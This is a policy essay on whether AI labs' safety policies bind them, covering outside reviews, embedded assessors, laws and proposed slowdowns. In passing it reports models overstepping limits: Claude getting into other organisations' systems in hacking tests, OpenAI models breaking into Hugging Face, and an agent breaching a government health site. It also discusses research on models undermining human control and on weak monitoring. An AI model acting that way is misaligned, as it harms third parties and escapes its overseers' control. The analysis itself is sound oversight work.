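An action is good evidence that a lab is serious about safety if an unserious lab would be unlikely to take it. Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 50% chance that a lab is serious. If 90% of serious labs and 80% of unserious ones would publish a safety policy, seeing the policy raises that chance to only 53%. If 60% of serious labs but only 10% of unserious ones would accept an expensive delay, seeing the delay raises it to 86%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why outsiders should give more weight to a lab's sacrifices than to its published policies.

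CSET's example from the AI industry is Claude. Anthropic had a version in 2022 but held it back until another company had released a similarly capable product. CSET interpreted this as a sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT seemed to provoke, and classed what Anthropic gave up as an installment cost. Anthropic probably gave up a lot, because it might have attracted some of the users who rushed to ChatGPT.

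However, the case is weak evidence of a constraint. Anthropic had not yet published any rule requiring the delay. Outsiders mostly learned of it afterwards and couldn't check the reasons for it.

Some observers also read a promise into this restraint. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, claims that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that the company would release only "second-best" models. Anthropic later released Claude 3 Opus and other models at the frontier. Because the supposed promise was not a published rule, the two sides had no text to settle whether Anthropic had broken it. Outsiders can learn something from a costly act about the people in charge at the time, but the act doesn't commit those people to doing the same again.

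Amodei himself pointed to Anthropic's sacrifices to defend the company in a public exchange with Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises both sides. Calvin had listed nine reasons to doubt the company, including $500 billion in deals for computing power and the removal of the promise to pause. Amodei replied that Anthropic's sacrifices over the past year far outweighed these, including strict biological safeguards, the delay of Mythos and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. He treated the computing deals as ordinary business and defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility.

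Mowshowitz accepts that the sacrifices were substantial, but thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them. If so, those sacrifices are weaker evidence that its principles constrain it than their size suggests. Anthropic's scaling policy also didn't require most of the choices Amodei cites. The main exception is the biological safeguards, which the policy required once a model might cross a threshold.

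### Five decisions

The table's columns apply the questions to five decisions. Anthropic introduced safeguards in May 2025, removed its pause promise in February 2026 and withheld Mythos Preview in April. OpenAI slowed Astra down in August and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra in September.

| Question | ASL-3 safeguards | Pause promise removed | Mythos Preview withheld | Astra slowed | GPT-6.1 Astra cancelled |
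|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could the lab clearly break the rule? | Partly: the threshold was vague | Partly: it was unclear when the promise applied | No rule required it | Partly: "many" critical systems is vague | No rule left cancellation as the only option |
| Did the rule come first? | Yes | Yes, in 2023 | No rule | Yes, in 2025 | A general test for release did |
| Who could waive it? | Anthropic | Anthropic, by rewriting it | Nothing to waive | OpenAI's leadership | OpenAI's leadership |
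| Was caution costly? | Yes: classifiers and blocked requests | A pause would have been | Yes, though publicity repaid some of it | Yes: halted training and more monitoring | Yes: a product due within weeks |
| Would the lab have done the same without the rule? | Probably not so soon | Anthropic never paused under it | Yes | Partly, because of the Hugging Face break-in | Probably |
| Did the rule change just before it applied? | Yes, in the same month | Possibly | No | No, but a rewrite began that month | No finished change |
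| Could outsiders check? | The classifiers, but not the security | The texts, but not the discussions | Partly, through government tests | Very little | Hardly at all |

Of the five, the ASL-3 safeguards are the best evidence that a rule made a difference. Anthropic's policy already required them for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or similar weapons. Anthropic applied them when it couldn't rule out that a model had this ability. It might have built some classifiers anyway, but the policy gave it a reason to have them ready by a particular launch. The evidence is weaker for security, because Anthropic narrowed that part of the standard in the same month.

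Anthropic dated its new policy 24 February 2026, the day its staff began to use Mythos Preview, the strongest model it had built. The date alone doesn't show that Anthropic dropped its old promise because of this model, since staff had seen discussions of something like the new policy in January 2025. But because of the change, nobody found out whether Anthropic would have kept the promise with a model that strong.

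No rule required Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview from the public or OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. Each lab gave something up, which reflects well on the people who made the decisions. But the decisions are a poor guide to what the labs will do next, because the same people could choose differently when a rival is closer or money is short. Outsiders can at least examine what Anthropic knew. *The Deferral Trap*, a University of Maryland article, notes that Anthropic published a 244-page system card for a model it did not intend to release to the public. OpenAI has published nothing comparable for Astra.

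OpenAI's framework required part of the Astra delay, and managers chose the rest. Outsiders could much more easily understand why the restrictions began than why OpenAI thought it could release the model 25 days later. The restrictions began because of what the model could do, which other testers could measure if they had access, while the release depended on OpenAI's view that its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

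A lab could make its principle testable by naming in advance a result that would stop a release. For example, it might promise not to release a model rated Critical if outside experts find a universal jailbreak within 500 hours, and to let those experts publish the result. The number would be somewhat arbitrary, and passing would not prove that the model was safe. But everyone would know what counted as failing before the lab was under pressure to launch.

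### What the scoring studies measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assessed 16 companies that had made eight promises to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The promises covered testing, security and public reporting, among other subjects.

The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They counted only evidence that the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. This produced 480 judgements. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after the first group, came last with 13%.

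The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average score of 17%. That is 8 points out of a possible 48, from three indicators for each of 16 companies. Eleven companies scored no points.

A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no adequate evidence in a company's own publications that it protected its weights. The company may still have protected them, and may have good reasons not to publish its security arrangements. Some of the companies also mostly don't develop their own models. The scores therefore measure how much of each promise outsiders can verify. They are less useful for judging how well a company kept it, because a superficial test and a thorough one score the same on a yes-or-no indicator.

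Wang and colleagues suggest that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did to meet it. The report would partly serve to show whether they had changed anything because of the promise. Outsiders usually lack this information, but a company would have an incentive to describe its existing plans as changes.

Stelling and colleagues, who worked with the organisation SaferAI, scored 12 frontier safety frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere's lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

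These figures are low partly because the researchers compared a young field with industries that have had decades of practice, as they acknowledge. One of them had also led the earlier paper that proposed the standard. Comparing the companies with each other is therefore more informative. A company that adopted the best practice any of the 12 had for each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Competitors had already put those practices in writing, so a company can't easily dismiss them as impractical.

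Several of their findings concern whether a framework can constrain a lab. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps, including pausing development, and often didn't specify who would make the final decision. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors. Only Anthropic gave much detail about an executive responsible for risk.

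The study measures written commitments, which a company may exceed or fail to keep. Its scores also go out of date quickly. Two months after the study appeared, Anthropic replaced the framework that had scored highest.

The AI Safety Index, from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, covers more than frameworks. It has 33 indicators in six domains, according to Stelling and colleagues. The December 2025 edition gave Anthropic and OpenAI the highest overall grade, a C+, and gave no company better than a D on existential safety. These grades are easy to compare, but combining so many subjects into one grade can hide a company's failure to keep a particular promise.

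### Lapses in 2025

Promises that involve a date or a document are the easiest for outsiders to check. In February 2025 xAI published a draft safety framework and said it would have a revised version within three months. It missed the May deadline and published the revision in August.

Disputes over system cards were less clear. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, describing it as experimental, but published its model card, a shorter kind of system card, about three weeks later. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card and argued that it wasn't a frontier model. Google was in effect claiming that its usual practice didn't apply yet, and OpenAI was claiming that its usual practice didn't apply to this model.

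The White House commitments were similarly open to argument about which models they covered. Wang and colleagues explain that the first seven companies' commitments covered only models more powerful than the current industry frontier. When eight more companies signed in September 2023, the wording changed to models more powerful than the company's own most advanced one. A company could therefore release a widely used model and reasonably claim that its commitments didn't cover it.

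Outsiders find it harder still to notice when a lab shortens its tests. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given staff and outside groups days to evaluate its latest models, though they had sometimes had months for earlier ones. The public learned of this only because people had talked to the newspaper. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. That may be true, but OpenAI had set itself no minimum testing time, so the dispute was about whether the testing was good enough rather than whether OpenAI had broken a rule.

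A lab can break its own rules without intending to or noticing, which is a good reason to have outsiders check. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post that examines the company's report from a security perspective, Anthropic disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in its classifiers for known chemical and biological weapons. It had relied on those safeguards when it rated the risk, and had to revise its earlier assessment.

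### What outside reviewers have found

METR has done much of this work. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that assessed the risk that AI agents used inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. In May, METR (2026) judged that an Anthropic report hadn't adequately supported its conclusions about automated research, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public version.

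An outside review can expose problems before the reviewer writes anything, because the lab has to gather evidence for someone who might question it. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems during hacking tests, having searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that while gathering transcripts for METR in August, the company found a set that its search had missed, which revealed a fourth incident from January. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

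In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's main claim about misalignment, which was that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its efforts to train the models well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

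If the risk is low because the models aren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm, it may stop being low when Anthropic trains a stronger one. A company can also conclude that the risk is low for this reason even if its rules or safeguards have done little. METR's reason for agreeing with Anthropic is therefore the most important part of its review.

The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, which contained examples that the company left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

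METR soon got much better access. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to its tools and systems as its own risk team has. The six also got company computers and desks, and Anthropic can't veto the publication of their risk analysis.

Better access for reviewers hasn't always meant better evidence for the public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that this evidence could help other developers move faster, a real danger if it concerns how to speed up AI research. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

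Readers can miss important information because of a small difference in wording. Anthropic told the public in August that AI had sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two but added that it was plausible the true figure exceeded it. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Outsiders most needed a precise figure here because a doubling was part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research.

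### OpenAI's embedded assessors

On 12 September 2026 Altman promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" inside OpenAI. Ten days later the company published its priorities for outside assessments. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that one of the company's seven principles was time to fix problems before findings are published. That makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could use, but it could delay a finding until after the model is released.

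OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour) and Goodfire (an interpretability company). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says its team will ask, among other things, whether training gives models a reason to undermine human control, and whether anyone could detect a model's reasoning about doing so.

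Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed terms. Transluce will study OpenAI's own alignment tests and see raw records of the models' reasoning. It takes no payment and will report which requests for further access OpenAI turned down. OpenAI must approve the staff involved and can ask for redactions. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full report.

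| Review | Access | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Ten business days of tests through an API | Anthropic could edit the summary |
| METR on misalignment at Anthropic, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Anthropic could veto or redact it, but didn't |
| METR on automated research at Anthropic, November | The internal report and extensive other private data | Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence |
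| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months | It must confirm what staff say independently or get OpenAI to attest to it |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from December | Six weeks, including at least one unreleased model | It can't publish results about internal-only models |

Transluce says that this is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, made the same objection in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors could ask to speak to employees it hadn't approved in advance.

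Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme because OpenAI voluntarily chose credible groups. But he concluded that it didn't meet Altman's commitment, and thought Goodfire's part looked more like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Both judgements seem right, and they were easy to reach because Altman had promised something fairly specific. If he had promised only "meaningful access", OpenAI could have claimed to have delivered it.

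Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR, an outside reviewer, has too few staff, is too close to the labs and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

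METR has criticised Anthropic's monitoring, arguments and choice of words, so its published conclusions appear independent. But Gyges is right that METR has limited authority. It can report a weak safeguard but can't make Anthropic fix it, and it needs the company's permission to return.

### What the reviews cannot see

People can easily read too much into an outside group's tests of a model, because a company can truthfully announce an independent evaluation even when nobody has checked whether the company followed its own rules. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, METR tested how much the model could speed up AI research. METR (2026) stated that this work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, and the tests didn't assess the model's alignment.

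Reviews also arrive late. METR's two reviews of Anthropic's August report covered Anthropic's models as of 15 July, but METR published them 97 and 113 days later. By then, Anthropic had been working on successors to those models for months. Such a review can catch a bad argument before the next report, but it usually can't affect the decision to release or use the models it covers.

Reviewers also depend on the lab's records, and the lab doesn't always know what records it has. Anthropic's first search missed transcripts of its own tests. An embedded team might find such a gap, but only if its agreement with the lab lets it look at the relevant records. At OpenAI, METR can set its own priorities within the largest reinforcement learning run, but its first assessment won't cover other runs. That limit matters because the Hugging Face break-in didn't happen in a run of that kind.

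The largest gap in outside review is how labs make release decisions. Reviewers mostly study models, tests and monitoring, which can show whether a safeguard works. They rarely see managers decide that it works well enough, or learn what the managers would have done without the rule. None of the four organisations assessing OpenAI has announced a plan to examine how the company decides on releases, though Transluce will see some of its safety-case documents. If assessors could also read the dissent reports that OpenAI's guidelines call for, and publish how often these reports changed a decision, outsiders would have much better evidence of whether the rules constrain the company.

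## Can law make the labs' principles binding?

Outside reviewers can report that a lab has ignored its own policy, but they can't punish it. A legislature can make the policy binding without setting safety standards itself. It can require the lab to write, publish and follow a policy, and give a public official the power to sue if the lab doesn't. California was the first state to do this, and New York's version takes effect on 1 January 2027.

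### What the laws require

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. The law firm Goodwin (2025) explains that since 1 January 2026 the most advanced developers have had to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, share their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The law also protects whistleblowers. The strictest requirements apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with over 10²⁶ computing operations. In 2025, a company that broke its own policy risked only embarrassment, but a company of this size now faces a civil penalty if it "fails to comply with its own AI framework", according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill.

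New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. She objected that the first text imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports. The final version closely follows California's law but also creates an office in the state's financial regulator that can write further rules.

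The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. The EU's Code of Practice sets out one way to comply, which includes writing a safety framework and a report on each model. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must still meet the Act's requirements some other way.

| Law | In force in December 2026? | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
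|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Yes, since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | No, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act, with the Code | Yes: duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Depends on the harm | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

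A company with $20 billion in annual revenue could owe a fine of $600 million in the EU but only $1 million for a single violation in California. If a new model brought in $100 million a month, its sales would cover the Californian fine in about seven hours. A public finding that the company had broken a safety law might hurt it more than that fine, especially if its customers are banks or hospitals.

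### The incentive to promise little

Requiring labs to follow their own policies makes specific promises legally riskier than vague ones, because vague promises are hard to break. A lab can also change its policy. California requires it to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days of any material change, but doesn't require the new version to be as strong as the old.

Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its general promise to pause. The law probably wasn't the cause, since the idea of removing the promise was older than the law, but any company's lawyers now have a good reason to prefer a policy like the new one.

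Supporters of these laws can reply that a lab can't comply by publishing an empty framework. SB 53 lists subjects that the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and risks from internal use. It also bans misleading statements about compliance. Before 2026, a lab could have deleted its framework without having to explain why. This approach is also easier to pass because it writes into law what many labs already do. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on publishing and implementing safety frameworks, even though politics has turned against stricter AI rules since 2023.

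The reply shows that the laws are better than nothing, but labs still have an incentive to be vague. New York is better placed to deal with this if its new office uses its rule-making power to demand detail. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other organisations asked lawmakers to go further and have the government, "not AI companies", set mandatory standards.

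### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI had rated High for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. The company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and said it was being cautious, according to Fortune (2026).

Within a week, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework calls for special safeguards to stop models with high cybersecurity risk from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

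OpenAI answered that the group had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". Fortune reports that OpenAI considers the extra safeguards necessary only when high cybersecurity risk occurs "in conjunction with" the ability to act independently over long periods. OpenAI had explained this in the safety report it published with the model.

OpenAI may well have meant this all along, but it published the explanation together with the first model that benefited from it, so nobody could have relied on that reading beforehand. If a company can decide what its own ambiguous rule means on the day the rule first applies, a legal duty to follow the rule does little to constrain the company.

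The Midas Project couldn't settle the dispute either, because only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. In February, the Midas Project had made an allegation and OpenAI had denied it, but nobody had ruled on which reading was correct. The dispute arose only because OpenAI had tied specific safeguards to a specific risk level, and a vaguer framework would have given the Midas Project much less to complain about.

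Incident reporting has a similar problem with definitions. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI didn't report an incident in May 2026 involving RubyGems, a library of shared software. The company also hasn't said whether it told the EU's AI Office about its agent's breach of an Australian government health site in June. LawAI suspects that uncertainty about what the law covers is part of the reason, and wants regulators to interpret the reporting duty more broadly.

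California will publish its first annual summary of reported incidents in 2027 at the earliest. The state must anonymise and combine the reports, so the public will learn how often incidents are reported but probably not which labs were involved.

### Approval before release or correction afterwards

These laws mostly let a lab release a model and face the consequences later. This approach suits harms that start small and can be traced to a company, and it doesn't delay models that turn out to be safe. But a fine can't reverse a pandemic, and a company can't pay for damage that exceeds its assets.

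Requiring approval before release deals with both problems if the government can tell a dangerous model from a safe one. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on one policy blueprint, argues that such a requirement would bind labs only to the extent that the government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that because there are only about five frontier labs, the government might do the tests faster and more independently than a new industry of private assessors.

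Approval also comes too late for some of the failures of 2026. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, so a government check just before release wouldn't have prevented the break-in. To cover that kind of accident, the law would also need to apply to training and internal use.

Even without a licensing law, the US government already intervenes in model releases. In June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* covered Amodei's call for mandatory federal testing. Two days later, the government used an export-control order to force Claude Fable 5 offline. A statute could give officials clearer power to stop a model, and give companies advance notice of the standard they must meet and a way to appeal.

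### Three bills before Congress

By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three substantial bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

| Question | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act, revised | SAFE AI Act, discussion draft |
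|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed it? | Senator Adam Schiff | Representative Lori Trahan | Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Could the government block a release? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Would a lab need approval for each advanced model? | Yes | No | It would have to meet federal standards |
| Who would do the testing? | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the labs |
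| Would the federal government set binding safety standards? | Through its licences | No | Yes |

The MONITOR Act would make a lab wait for permission before releasing a model, while the FRONTIER Act would let it release the model unless the government intervened. A slow or understaffed regulator would therefore delay releases under the MONITOR Act and miss dangerous ones under the FRONTIER Act.

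The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that deals directly with AI that builds better AI. Under it, CAISI could require a lab to limit how fast its models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight, so CAISI could in practice ban fully automated AI research. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release. Developers would be liable when their models harm third parties through actions nobody intended, which seems to describe what happened to Hugging Face.

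The government could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the SAFE AI Act would take 18 months to come into effect. In about eight months, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to its partners, then Fable 5, then Fable 5.2, so the labs could be several model generations further on by the end of those 18 months.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. The earlier July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. The change matters because state laws are the only US laws of this kind so far, and all three federal bills may fail. Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

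### The calls for a shared slowdown

Some of the pressure for stricter rules now comes from inside the labs. On 28 July 2026, employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement that more than 1,300 people eventually signed, including chief executives and chief scientists. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, as the Office of Rep. Whitesides describes it. They wanted governments to be able to carry out a slowdown, but didn't ask for an immediate one.

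In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and called for the slowdown itself. His reasons were that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet.

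Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He calls current models an "almost endless gold mine" of insight, so he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. This resembles OpenAI's argument for learning from each model in turn, but Amodei uses it to justify going more slowly.

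His plan had three steps: evaluators working inside each lab, common standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the call within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the labs most of their chips, disagreed.

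Amodei's November essay outlined legislation based on the plan. Companies at or near the frontier would have to assess a model's risks when they start training it or using it internally. The government or licensed testers could block training as well as release. Either could also be blocked if a model reached a capability threshold and safety hadn't kept up.

The outline also includes the legal wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one, although Anthropic's own wait is only 14 days. If a lab normally produced a new generation every 120 days and could do nothing useful during the wait, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by 12%, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by 50% to 75%. The real effect would be smaller, because staff could keep working with older models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’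 on AI* (2026) describes the gap as a sign of the commercial pressure on Anthropic. The company says it may extend its own wait over time.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that the companies would be shaping regulation to serve themselves. Strict testing rules can protect firms already ahead, because they can afford to comply and a new competitor may not.

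Amodei wrote in September that a coordinated approach would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Critics object to the labs keeping that advantage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Unlike Sacks, Karpf wants regulation, but not by the industry itself.

Critics can point to a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make stopping a dangerous release legally harder than it already was.

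The November plan is harder to explain as self-interest. It would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so a small startup wouldn't have to comply, and the waiting period would bind Anthropic as much as any other company. Amodei also changed his company's position on state laws. In June, Anthropic argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that states should stay free to regulate matters outside the safety functions covered by a federal law. By November, Amodei thought states should be free to go further in most areas, including safety. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him adding that compliance with AI legislation shouldn't protect a company from being sued, which a company that mainly wanted protection would be unlikely to request.

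Sacks is right that the leading labs would benefit from a rule that preserved their lead. Congress can reduce that benefit by setting the standards itself and having officials with no stake in the labs apply them. Rejecting every rule that a lab supports would leave those labs in charge of their own safety.

### What a shared rule would need

A shared rule largely removes the labs' main objection to pausing, which is that a careful company would fall behind less careful ones. A lab with a three-month lead would cut it to one month by waiting two months alone, but would keep the full lead if its rival also waited two months. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei calling even six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart.

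Labs that agree on such a rule among themselves may break antitrust law, because they would be competitors jointly limiting what they produce. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination would need government support. A rule also has to cover the least careful lab, the one that worries the others most, and a voluntary agreement would leave it out.

The same objection applies at the national level. Amodei estimates that the US leads China by at most six to twelve months in most cases. If Chinese labs didn't slow down and each American wait shortened the lead by the full 60 to 90 days, a six-month lead would disappear after two or three generations of models. It would probably last longer, because Chinese labs learn partly from American models and would have less to copy. Amodei wants to protect the lead with tighter chip export controls, but those may make China less willing to cooperate.

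An international rule would need a way to check compliance. Governments could count advanced chips and inspect large data centres to help detect a forbidden training run. A waiting period is much harder to verify, because a lab that breaks it uses the same computers and the same model as one that obeys. Inspectors would have to see what the model was working on, and few governments would readily give foreign inspectors that access. Governments would also need to agree on which models count as much stronger, and on what happens to a country that cheats.

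So far the United States and China have agreed on much less. In September the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could give both governments the same early evidence of danger, though it can't slow anyone down.
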